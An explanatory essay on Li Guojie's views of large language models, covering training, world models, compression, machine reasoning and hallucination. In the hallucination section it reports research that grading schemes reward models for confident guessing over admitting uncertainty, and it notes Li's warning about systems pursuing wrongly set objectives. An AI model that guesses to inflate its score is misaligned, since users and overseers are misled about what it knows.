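# Li Guojie on the limits of large models and common misconceptions about them

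## Li Guojie and the beliefs about AI he disputes

Li Guojie (李国杰) is a Chinese computer scientist who designed some of his country's early supercomputers. Since 2024, he has written a series of papers on what large models are, what they can do and what people wrongly believe about AI. A large model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training it on very large amounts of data. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Li calls large models a historic breakthrough and thinks they may hold a working picture of the world. But he also holds that nobody can yet explain them, that they imitate existing knowledge, and that they are not certain to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level ability.

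Li was born in Hunan in 1943 and graduated from Peking University in 1968. He then spent about ten years outside research, working at a military reclamation farm in Guizhou, a transistor factory and a computer factory, before entering graduate school in 1978 (China Daily, 2022). He received his doctorate from Purdue University in 1985 and returned to China in 1987 to join the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He directed the institute from 2000 to 2011 and is now its chief scientist, according to the Shenzhen University of Advanced Technology profile *Honorary College Master Guojie Li* (2023). In 1995 he founded the computer maker Dawning and entered the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Purdue University's alumni page *Dr. Guojie Li* names him as chief designer of the Dawning 1000, a massively parallel machine, and lists efficient search methods among his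 research fields. In January 2026 the China Computer Federation, of which he is honorary chairman, gave him one of its two Life Achievement Awards for 2025. The citation (CCF, 2026) praises his work on high-performance computers, general-purpose processors and strategic planning. It does not mention large models, which Li writes about mostly as a well-placed observer.

### His texts, 2024 to 2026

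In the first journal issues of 2024, Li published *AI4R: The Fifth Scientific Research Paradigm* (2024), which described AI-driven research as a new way of doing science, and *Big Data and Computing Models* (2024), which argued that AI had succeeded because it changed the model of computation and that computing power was not the essential cause. Later that year, in *The Intelligent Era Calls for New Research Methods* (2024), he asked scientists to temporarily tolerate "black-box" models, whose inner workings people cannot explain. After that autumn's Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry went to AI-related work, Li rejected the complaint that this was a sad day for the two sciences in *Why Does 2024 Nobel Prize Favor Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

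The broadest of his surveys is *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025), which he finished in December 2024 and published in January 2025. He wrote *Thoughts on the DeepSeek Triggered Path of AI Development* (2025) in early February, while the low-cost models of the Chinese company DeepSeek were still disrupting stock markets. It appeared in *Science & Technology Review*, volume 43, issue 3, and attacks what Li calls the superstition that high computing power and high spending are the only way forward. The same journal published *What Kind of Discipline Is Artificial Intelligence Exactly?* (2025) in October 2025. All three are reviews and commentary, with no experiments of Li's own. The source for his July 2026 remarks is only a one-sentence video caption. In *Academician Li Guojie Takes Apart Three Core Questions of the AI Race*, the newspaper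 *21st Century Business Herald* (2026) reports him as saying that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is unlikely to produce real AGI alone, and that trustworthy AI and domestic computing hardware are what matter now.

A list of common misconceptions about AI also circulates under Li's name, but no original with a title, venue and date has been found. Li does dispute many beliefs about AI in his signed papers.

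In the January 2025 paper, Li declines to choose between optimists and pessimists and tells his readers to be sober promoters of AI. He contrasts such people with those who only watch, and still more with those who want to push the technology back. He writes that China must not miss its opportunity out of fear of losing control, but adds that AI is still in the age of Galileo and lacks a basic theory.

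### How a large language model works

Several of Li's arguments depend on how large models are trained. Developers collect a huge amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training text already contains the true next token, so a program can score the prediction. If the model gave the true token a probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. Backpropagation calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the error, and the program adjusts every parameter accordingly. This stage of training consists only of repeating these steps over trillions of tokens. Developers don't write rules of grammar or facts about the world into the network.

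A model writes by running the same prediction step in a loop. It computes the probabilities, a program picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. In *What Exactly Did ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models Get Right?*, the linguist Yuan Yulin (2025) points out that this method produces text that is coherent in content as well as grammar. This is much more puzzling than good grammar alone would be.

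The error score also measures compression. In base 2, −log *p* is the number of bits that an ideal code needs to store the token, so a model that predicts text well can compress it into few bits. *Informational, Computational, and Statistical Limits of Large Language Models* describes the models as both next-token predictors and compressors, and Li was already calling compression their essence in 2024.

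After this training, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, people rate the model's responses, and developers adjust its parameters to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. For R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek relied on problems with known solutions. A program graded the model's attempts, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a system to raise its score.

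### Imitation and the Turing test

Many people suppose that the purpose of AI is to imitate human beings. Li deals with this most fully in the October 2025 paper. He starts from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts the field's aims into four: thinking like people, acting like people, thinking rationally and acting rationally. Li does not give them equal weight. If aeronautical engineers had made imitation their goal, he writes, they would have tried to build machines that fly like pigeons and can even fool real pigeons. They got into the air because they studied aerodynamics and used wind tunnels. (The pigeons already appear in Russell and Norvig's book.)

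Li replaces the imitator with the rational agent, which need not think or act like a person. It perceives its surroundings and picks the action with the best expected result on a performance measure that people choose. Formally, after observations *s* it chooses the action *a* that maximises E[*U* | *s*, *a*], where *U* is that measure. Li calls this machine rationality. He says human reasoning draws on experience, intuition, feeling and morals and looks for causes, while the machine works from correlations toward a given objective.

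Li prefers an approach to AI that doesn't imitate the brain, for two reasons. First, imitating the brain requires understanding how it works, which is a task for neuroscience and cognitive science. Those fields separated from AI once researchers saw how long the basic work would take. Second, he objects on moral grounds, because complete imitation would produce a full replacement for people, and he wants tools that strengthen them.

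Li was less receptive to the aeroplane analogy nine months earlier. In the January 2025 paper, he mentions scholars who use it to show that machine intelligence need not copy the brain. He replies that the brain is the only organ of advanced intelligence that evolution has produced on Earth, so using it as a reference may still be a shortcut. He would also like engineers to learn from its energy efficiency, since it runs on about 20 watts. The two papers are compatible, because engineers can learn from that efficiency without trying to build a machine that passes for a person. But the analogy is probably better taken as an illustration than as an argument, since Li resists it in January and relies on it in October.

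The bigger problem for Li's claim is how language models are trained. In the first and largest stage, they learn to imitate people by predicting what a person wrote next. Only the later reinforcement learning resembles Li's rational agent, with a score to maximise. Li partly concedes this when he lists large models among the systems that combine the four aims. His claim holds up well as a view of what AI is for, but it leaves out imitation, the main step in how the most successful systems arose.

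Li's opinion of the Turing test changed during 2025. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. In January 2025 Li wrote that AI researchers had pursued this goal for decades and had finally reached it in some areas, which he considered without doubt a historic breakthrough. In his DeepSeek essay a month later, he described passing the test in certain applications as only an interim result, with true general intelligence still a good way off. By October he was writing that the test really measures how easily people are fooled, and that it does not matter whether a machine passes.

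These statements are technically compatible, since a feat can be historic even if its goal was badly chosen. But within a year Li went from giving the test very great weight to giving it none. He does not mention this shift or cite any trial in which a machine passed or failed, and no new finding about the test seems to have prompted the change. In January he was assessing what AI had achieved, while in October he was asking what AI is for, and fooling a judge has little bearing on that question.

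### Problems without clear rules

After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many people concluded that AI suits only problems with fixed rules and a clear winner. In the October 2025 paper, Li disputes this, citing machine translation and the generation of text and images, which have neither.

Some problems are hard only because the possibilities multiply. Ten sample points cover a line reasonably well, but the same density in 100 dimensions takes 10^100 points. By Li's figures, a protein of 100 amino acids has about 9^100 possible shapes, or roughly 10^95, and there are 10^540 possible chip designs. He explains that deep networks avoid this difficulty by fitting a function instead of searching blindly. Neighbouring parts of the data are related, patterns recur, and a few hidden features account for much of the variation, so a network that learns those features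 never has to examine most of the combinations. This ability is impressive, but it does not refute the people who drew the lesson from AlphaGo, because Go is itself a problem of this type.

Li bases his argument on what planners call wicked problems, a term he takes from a 1973 paper by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. People disagree about what a wicked problem consists of. Its solutions can be better or worse but never simply right, and an attempt can permanently change the situation, so nobody gets a second try. Li's example is translating a Chinese classic into English, which has no agreed standard of correctness. AI handles such problems by approximation. For example, a programmer who cannot define "cat" can collect millions of pictures of cats, have a network output the probability that a new picture shows one, and train it to reduce an error score.

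The description is accurate, but it also shows the limit of the argument. Li says that these methods formalise a fuzzy problem so that people can train, optimise and evaluate a system on it, which means that somebody turns an open problem into a closed one by choosing the data and the score. When he compares human and machine rationality, he describes machines as optimising under *known* goals. This approach works well for translation, because a reader can discard a poor version and ask for another, but badly for planning a new motorway, because residents disagree about the goal and the city cannot undo the construction.

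The belief Li disputes is wrong as stated, because people have put far more than board games into a form that a network can learn. Translation and image generation are not enough to support his further claim that AI is evolving from closed systems toward general intelligence in an open world.

### A branch of computer science

Li's earlier articles defined AI as a branch of computer science, as did the AAAI, the field's main scientific society. In October 2025 he wrote that developments in recent years had changed his view. He was already moving away from it that January, when he traced the classification to Turing's suggestion that computation is equivalent to intelligence and remarked that intelligence may be broader than computation.

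Li contrasts AI with traditional computer science, where the problem is exactly defined, a programmer writes the rules, and anyone can check whether the answer is correct. In AI the problem is vague, data replace the rules, and a satisfactory answer is enough. He thinks people usually overlook another difference. A sorting program applies one fixed procedure to every list, while an AI system works on a particular case and can exploit its features, such as a symmetry or a local pattern. He says large models do much of this by guessing and checking, using feedback from each trial to guide the next. He connects this method with the nondeterministic Turing machine, an idealised computer that can guess a solution and then only has to verify it, and counts the method among the important reasons for AI's recent advances.

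The contrast is too simple, because computer scientists have studied approximate, randomised and heuristic methods for decades. Li's early research on efficient search is an example. He does establish that AI now takes a good deal from other fields, including statistics, neuroscience and linguistics. Li notes that China's education ministry has drawn the same conclusion and made intelligence science and technology a top-level interdisciplinary subject.

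Li does not think AI is a mature field. He uses the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's term "pre-paradigm" for its current stage, in which rival theories compete and researchers have not agreed on what a good explanation looks like. The transformer dominates deep learning, but Li does not see it playing that role in symbolic reasoning, causal learning or robotics. He suggests that AI may never leave this stage because people stop calling its successes AI once they become routine, as happened with text recognition and expert systems.

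### The "silicon species"

Li spends the fewest words on the idea that AI is a new silicon species about to replace or conquer humanity. In January 2025 he called the species view a guess or a belief without credible scientific grounds. In October he associated such predictions with self-published online media and described them as science fantasy that doesn't deserve much attention. He also argued there that machine rationality cannot fully replace human rationality, because discovering new laws takes inspiration and sudden insight, and new drugs and materials still require people to do long, careful testing.

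These grounds are weak. Clinical trials demand labour now, but that may change, and Li gives no argument for his remark about inspiration. He made a better point in January when he observed that nobody has settled what large models are. Mathematicians see them as a way to fit functions in many dimensions, physicists see them as systems that settle into their lowest energy, and the biological picture is another candidate. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of replacement, but it hardly justifies confidently dismissing them.

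Although Li scorns the prophecy, he takes the danger seriously. He warns in the same October paper that a system with a wrongly set objective, or one that chooses its goals entirely on its own, could carry out a harmful task very efficiently. In January, a few pages after telling readers not to let fear of losing control hold them back, he called for strong supervision and explicit rules on which kinds of autonomous AI nobody may build, as governments already have for nuclear weapons and gene editing.

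## Whether large models understand or only fit statistics

Nobody has settled what large models are, so Li can hold two views of them that seem to conflict. Early in the January 2025 paper, he writes that they have moved beyond parroting and formed a model of the world. Four pages later, he writes that they imitate existing knowledge and do not search for new knowledge.

### The case against understanding

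The sceptical argument starts from how large models are trained. They predict from a probability distribution over what people have already written, so Li regards their output as imitation. In his view, AI's successes so far have been in efficiency at particular tasks, with no breakthrough in cognition. People, by contrast, can use theory and imagination to form a hypothesis when data are missing or even contradictory, and then test it by experiment.

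Li gives no example, but the case of Copernicus shows how strong the argument is. In 1543 the Earth-centred system predicted the planets' positions about as well as his Sun-centred one, and nobody could detect the yearly shift in the stars that a moving Earth should cause. Nearly every author held that the Earth stood still. A language model trained only on their books would have given "stands still" a very high probability, and doing so would have lowered its error score. Training it on more books of the same kind would have raised that probability further.

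The philosopher Zhang Liying takes a similar view in *Exploring the Inference Mechanism of Large Language Models*. Zhang describes a model's reasoning as pattern matching that works upward from how often pieces of language appear together, whereas people work downward from rules and unstated premises. But Zhang still counts the process as a kind of reasoning, a concession that makes it harder to claim that models only fit statistics.

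### Causes and correlations

In a table in his October 2025 paper, Li contrasts people, who look for causes, with machines, which work from correlations. He also traces human rationality to evolution and culture, and machine rationality to engineering. He says people can apply a lesson from one case to another, and he rates machines as harder to explain.

The difference matters most when somebody acts on a prediction. Suppose a drug works, but hospital patients who take it die more often than others because doctors give it only to the sickest. A system can safely use this correlation to predict deaths, but if it used the correlation to decide whom to treat, it would withhold the drug. Treatment decisions require an estimate of what would happen if the treatment changed, and the correlation alone doesn't provide one.

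Li's contrast fits the first stage of training better than what comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model's score depends on what the model itself did. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is doing a small experiment. Written text also contains a great deal of causal knowledge that people worked out earlier, which a model can learn without having to discover it. Li's argument is more plausible when it comes to finding new causes, which is harder.

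### More than a parrot

Li also suggests that the scaling law, the regular fall in prediction error as models grow, may reflect a conjecture long held by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that these networks resemble the brain in some way. In other words, he says, a large model is no longer a store of knowledge that can only parrot, and has formed a world model (an internal representation of how things are and behave) with some predictive power. He later adds that machine "understanding" may differ from the human kind, and that people will have to understand large models before they can say what machine understanding is. As evidence he cites two studies from MIT.

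The first comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Huh and colleagues tested whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another. For each input, they found its nearest neighbours in each of two networks and calculated the share that appeared in both. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared the neighbours again. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those in the vision models.

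Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because pictures and sentences come from the same world. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, whose prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. Li quotes the conjecture but leaves out the measured agreement between vision and language models, which reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. The score is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common, so with ten neighbours per item, 0.16 would mean fewer than two shared on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this agreement is strong or poor.

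They also work out, for an idealised world, what the shared representation would contain. If *f*(*a*) is the list of numbers for an observation *a*, a certain type of network learns lists for which

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) ≈ log [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)] + constant.

The left side measures how similar two lists are. The fraction on the right is how many times more likely *a* is near *b* than in general. If thunder is eight times more likely near lightning, the fraction is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3. In this derivation the model of reality is a set of statistics, which counts against treating the two as opposites. But the derivation also supports Li's point about causes, because the quantity is the same in both directions and so does not show whether lightning causes thunder or the reverse. Language models also use word order, so this limit may not fully apply to them. The derivation also assumes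 that each observation captures an event completely, but no caption captures everything in a photograph.

A later test supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Bigger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises chance agreement on many measures. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so more layers make a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Networks still matched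 in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

That remaining agreement is hard to explain if text models learn nothing about the things that text describes. With ten neighbours among 1,000 items, a single comparison would have a neighbour score of about 0.01 by chance. But a world model in Li's sense has to predict, and a system can know that cups belong near saucers without knowing what happens when a cup falls. Researchers also do not agree on what the networks would be converging to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation.

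*The Geometry of Concepts* (Yuxiao Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), the second study Li Guojie cites, examined one small model, Gemma-2-2b. It used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Li Guojie reports that the study found brain-like lobes and "semantic crystals". The lobes are groups of features that tend to be active in the same documents and also lie close together. Features for mathematics and code form one of them. In the weaker of two tests, the lobe result was 74 standard deviations from chance.

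The evidence for the crystals is weaker. In a perfect crystal, the step from "man" to "woman" would equal the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words would form a parallelogram. The first search found mostly noise. The shapes improved greatly once Yuxiao Li and colleagues removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as word length. Their method looks for directions that separate known groups of word pairs, so some of the improvement is to be expected. They also call their brain comparison playful and not meant to be precise. The study gives good evidence that a model arranges topics in an orderly way, but Li Guojie reads too much into it if he takes it as support for Hinton's conjecture.

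The earlier research that Yuxiao Li and colleagues review provides better evidence for a world model. Other researchers had found representations of Othello board positions inside networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. They had found representations of longitude and latitude, and of whether a statement is true, in a similar way. The Othello result is the strongest evidence, because the network received only lists of moves, and the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal.

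### Yuan Yulin's table

Yuan Yulin also argues that models build a world model, but bases the argument on the text they learn from. The opponents Yuan names include the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who hold that a model trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning. Their position resembles the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Yuan prefers to compare text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which distort the world but still carry information about its shape.

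To show how much information sentences can carry, Yuan took the first 500 sentences containing the word "table" in a Chinese corpus and picked out 33. A reader can learn from them that tables have legs and drawers, that people eat, write and play table tennis on them, that frightened cooks hide under them, and that hitting your head on one raises a bump. Yuan does the same with "hungry", which appears in sentences about rumbling stomachs, blurred vision and lack of money. Yuan largely agrees with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that a model feels no hunger, and compares the model to a person blind from birth who learns from others that grass is green.

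The examples show that text holds this knowledge for a reader who, like Yuan, already knows what a table is. A network at the start of training does not know this, so only studies of the network itself, like the Othello work, can establish that a model has used the knowledge in the text. Yuan also reports contrary evidence from a 2024 test by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had to predict how everyday actions such as boiling water change a situation. It was right only about 60% of the time. Yuan mentions the reply that 60% without special training already suggests a partial world model. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, so its score is weak evidence about them.

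Yuan and Li disagree less than believers and sceptics usually do, since both accept that language models have an approximate world model. Yuan concludes from this that language models can lead to general intelligence, while Li does not think they certainly will.

### Compression

In 2024 Li said flatly that the essence of large models is compression. By January 2025 he instead presented compression as a new way to look at an unanswered question, and credited the idea to the information theorist Li Ming, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and others.

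The better a model predicts a text, the more it can compress it, and the saving can be calculated exactly. If a model gives a probability of 1/2 to the word that actually comes next, an ideal code needs −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit to store that word. At a probability of 1/8, it needs 3 bits. A better model that raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/2 therefore saves 2 bits, or 2,000 bits if it does this for every word in a 1,000-word text. A receiver who runs the same model can recover the text perfectly.

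Li notes that petabytes of training data become terabytes or even gigabytes of parameters, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. But nobody can recover all the training text from the parameters, so they are more like a student's lecture notes than a zip file. The reduction alone does not show whether a model understands the text, since a student can take notes with or without following the lecture.

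There is a good argument that extreme compression would require something like understanding. Suppose the data contain many lines such as "17 × 24 = 408". A model that memorises answers saves bits only when a problem recurs, whereas a model that has learned to multiply saves bits on every problem, and the procedure takes little space to store. Hinton makes the same point with an example that Yuan retells. When asked what a compost heap has in common with an atomic bomb, GPT-4 answered that both speed up as they go, the heap by producing heat and the bomb by producing neutrons. Hinton's explanation is that storing a shared pattern once is more efficient than storing each case separately.

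The theoretical limit of compression is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. According to Li Guojie, Li Ming believes that a compressor that reached this limit would very likely be a general intelligence. However, no general method can calculate the limit, so nobody can say how close a given model is. Two models that fall short of it can have the same average code length even if one is better at spelling and style and the other is better at arithmetic. To find out which is which, researchers have to test the models on unfamiliar cases or examine their internal workings.

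### Guessing and checking

Li's account of machine reasoning as guesses plus verification is easiest to follow with a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to make every clause in a formula true, where each clause offers three options. Take these clauses:

- *x* or *y* or *z*
- not *x* or not *y* or *z*
- *x* or not *y* or not *z*

If we guess that *x* is false and that *y* and *z* are true, the first two clauses hold but the third fails. That feedback suggests changing *x* to true, after which all three hold. Checking a guess is quick, but a formula with *n* variables has 2^*n* possible guesses, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

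Some recent AI research looks much like this on a larger scale. Anthropic describes how, in August 2026, an employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When prompted to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. This produced a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, but not a proof of the hypothesis.

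Li's description is accurate but leaves out the part that most needs explaining. Random guesses would almost never succeed in a space of that size, so something in the network makes some guesses far more likely than others, and whether this counts as "understanding" is still the point in dispute.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In October 2026 a large model overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which it should not have been able to do if large models only imitate existing knowledge. Mathematicians had long suspected that 3-SAT has no really fast solution. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made this precise in 1999 by proposing that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, the hardest formulas take at least about 2^(δ*n*) steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarizes the hypothesis as saying that worst-case time grows exponentially. Hundreds of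 papers took the hypothesis as their starting point.

Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, disproved it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. (A running time of 2^√*n* would be one example.) The method also counts all the solutions. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reported in *The Sky Has Fallen in Computer Science* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human intervention. The proof has a version in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. OpenAI had announced a separate AI refutation on 26 October, a day before Anthropic's paper appeared.

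This is close to the Copernicus case, because a system that merely repeated the most probable view in the literature would have sided with the hypothesis. A theorem can be new and important without being useful, and this one has no practical use so far, at least in OpenAI's version. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that its main algorithm still tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables, far more than any computer can store.

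The 3-SAT result refutes Li's claim that large models imitate rather than discover, at least in mathematics. He could reply that he was describing the AI of December 2024, or that later models also learn by reinforcement and so do more than predict text. Either way, he would be conceding that the limit was temporary. The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a similar adjustment in March 2026, after Claude solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. He praised its "creative problem solving" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

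Some of Li's other statements hold up much better. In January 2025 he wrote that recent progress seemed to bear out a prediction he attributes to the mathematician Terence Tao, that AI would match or surpass the best human mathematicians within ten years. In an October 2025 paper, Li called AI a method for exploring the unknown and expected it to become a tool for inventing mathematical algorithms. A year later, an AI system invented an algorithm for 3-SAT. However, this result blurs a distinction he drew in the same paper between computer science, which seeks one procedure for all cases, and AI, which works on particular cases. The system worked on a particular question, but its answer was a procedure for every 3-SAT formula.

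The proof does not show whether the model understands what it proved. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, regardless of how the model produced them. The web page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as limited to "some parts".

The proof also doesn't settle Li's claim about hypotheses when data are missing or contradictory. A mathematician's axioms do not conflict in the way that measurements can, and software can check a proof easily and conclusively. In the physical sciences, researchers have to decide which observations to distrust and then pay for an experiment. Li's own example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins. He writes that it proposed no new biochemical theory but supplied "structure guesses" that scientists could explain, test and build theories on. He expects this division of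 labour to become normal in research. The 3-SAT proof makes the division look less permanent, but it doesn't show that a model could have done the scientists' share.

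## Hallucination, explainability and control

A chatbot may answer a question with a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, which researchers call a hallucination. A laboratory can catch a wrong prediction by AlphaFold 2 before anyone relies on it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a court case or a drug dose often has no such check.

### Two sides of one coin

In his 2024 paper *AI4R*, Li writes that large models' hallucinations and their astonishingly correct predictions both arise because machine cognition rests on randomness and probability distributions. He warns that if people forbid models to hallucinate, the models will also lose their emergent abilities, which appear unexpectedly once a system is complex enough. Li also discussed the causes of hallucination in *Big Data and Computing Models* that year.

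The way a model generates text supports much of this. Books and websites repeat Einstein's birthday so often that a model puts nearly all its probability on 14 March. For a minor official whose birthday appeared once or never in the training data, the same calculation spreads the probability over many dates. A program then picks one, and the answer is worded as confidently as the one about Einstein.

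Li made the remark in a policy argument against two beliefs that he thought were holding China back. One, which he found mainly among computer scientists, was that computers only execute what programmers wrote, so machine intelligence is nonsense. The other, which he suspected came mainly from government departments, was that nobody should use AI widely until its results are completely safe and trustworthy. His point about hallucination is a good answer to officials who demand zero errors.

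The claim that emergence depends on tolerating hallucinations is too strong as a claim about technology, as an example in Li's paper shows. Designing a processor requires 13 nines of accuracy, or about one error in ten trillion, which Li says neural networks cannot guarantee. A team at his institute therefore represented the circuit's logic in a different way, and in 2022 its program generated a 32-bit processor with 4 million logic gates in five hours. Li reports that this method also showed emergent abilities. If he is right, emergence is possible without tolerating hallucinations. However, the answers to most questions people ask chatbots can't be checked against an exact specification, as a circuit can.

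### The reward for guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a more detailed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Like Li, they hold that some errors follow from the statistics. Suppose someone uses a model to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting every statement to which the model gives a high enough probability. A model that generated only true statements would be good at this. So if the training data don't allow reliable sorting, the model will also generate falsehoods. Leaving out some smaller terms, they show that

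error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The share of facts that appear only once is a standard estimate of how much the data leave out.

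This explains why a model doesn't know some answers, but not why it guesses instead of admitting it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted 1 point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6). In general, with a penalty of *k* points, guessing raises the average score only if the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

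Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answers to 60 of them and 20% sure of the other 40, and it is right as often as these figures imply. If it answers every question, it gets 65 right and 35 wrong. If it declines the 40 doubtful ones, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Answering everything scores higher under ordinary grading, by 65 points to 57, but if each wrong answer loses a point, declining the doubtful questions scores higher, by 54 to 30.

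Li is partly right, because a model that stops guessing loses some correct answers. But in this example it loses only 8 while avoiding 32 errors, and it keeps every answer it was sure of. Whether that is better depends on how hard the answers are to check. A mathematician may want all 40 guesses if a program can verify the proofs, but a patient asking about a dose wants none of them. Li was writing about scientific research, where tolerating wrong guesses makes the most sense.

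### Whether anyone can eliminate hallucination

Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026), in *Large-Model Hallucination*, share Li's doubt that engineers can remove hallucination completely. They think tolerance for it should depend on the situation, and suggest adjusting a control called temperature to trade accuracy against creativity. Temperature changes how the program picks the next token. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the program at temperature *T* uses a probability proportional to *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*). For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the most likely one rises to about 0.66 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.42 at a temperature of 2. A low temperature makes the answers more consistent, but if the most likely answer is a false date, the model will give it more often.

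*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Xi Wang, Quan Shi and colleagues, 2026) also makes a mathematical case that hallucination is inevitable. It treats a language model as a computer that can make random choices, and one of its arguments uses diagonalisation. In its simplest form, this method numbers all possible models and questions. It then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model gets at least one question wrong.

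An argument of this kind does not show how often a model errs, and the questions it constructs may be ones nobody would ask. "I don't know" also counts as a wrong answer, although a model that always said it would be useless but would never hallucinate. The theorem therefore rules out a model that always answers correctly, but leaves open whether a model could answer many questions without hallucinating and decline the rest.

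Wang and colleagues also prove that a system can overcome the limit if it can look things up. They represent a model that retrieves documents before replying as an oracle machine, which in computing theory is a computer that can consult an outside source for answers it cannot calculate. In practice, retrieval overcomes the limit less completely, because the documents may be wrong or missing and the model may misread them.

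A University of Hong Kong test gives some reason to expect that retrieval helps. *Beware of AI Talking Nonsense*, by Jiang Zhenhui, Lu Yi and colleagues, compared 37 Chinese and American models (20 general, 15 reasoning and 2 combining both functions). It tested separately for factual hallucinations, which contradict the facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the context the user supplied. The models were better at avoiding faithfulness hallucinations, so they seem to do better when given the relevant material. GPT-5 came first in its thinking mode and second in its automatic mode. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro led the Chinese models but was well behind the best American ones. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

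Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wants to change the hardware and calculations that underlie word prediction. He told Zhang Shoulin (2026), in *Embedding Rules Beneath Large Models Can Reduce AI Hallucination*, that hallucination and unexplainability are basic problems of statistical systems and could become major risks. In his design, graphics processors run the statistical model, while an ordinary processor applies human knowledge, physical relations and other constraints to block predictions that violate them. His team has developed five generations of such chips, and in 2025 it ran a DeepSeek model on a single chip.

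Deng's examples come mostly from video, where the approach looks promising. His team encodes absolute time along with the picture, which would let a program reject a conclusion that puts one person in two distant places at once. A rule that would prevent a wrong birthday is harder to imagine, since any date is physically possible. Deng also gives no figure for how much the rules reduce hallucination, and he is describing his own team's products. In *AI4R*, Li calls a return to the old expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules, a hopeless path. Deng's rules only limit what a trained model can predict, so he is not proposing such a return. But people still have to write the rules, and AI moved from rules to data because people could not write enough of them.

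### Explaining a black box

If people could see why a model gave an answer, they could often tell whether to believe it. In January 2025 Li compared the lack of such explanations to the two "clouds" over physics at the start of the twentieth century, unsolved problems that led to relativity and quantum mechanics. He hopes this problem will also lead to a new theory.

People ask for AI they can explain because they believe only such systems are safe and controllable. Li Guojie doubts that a system can be both fully understood and intelligent, because a truly intelligent one may be too complex to explain.

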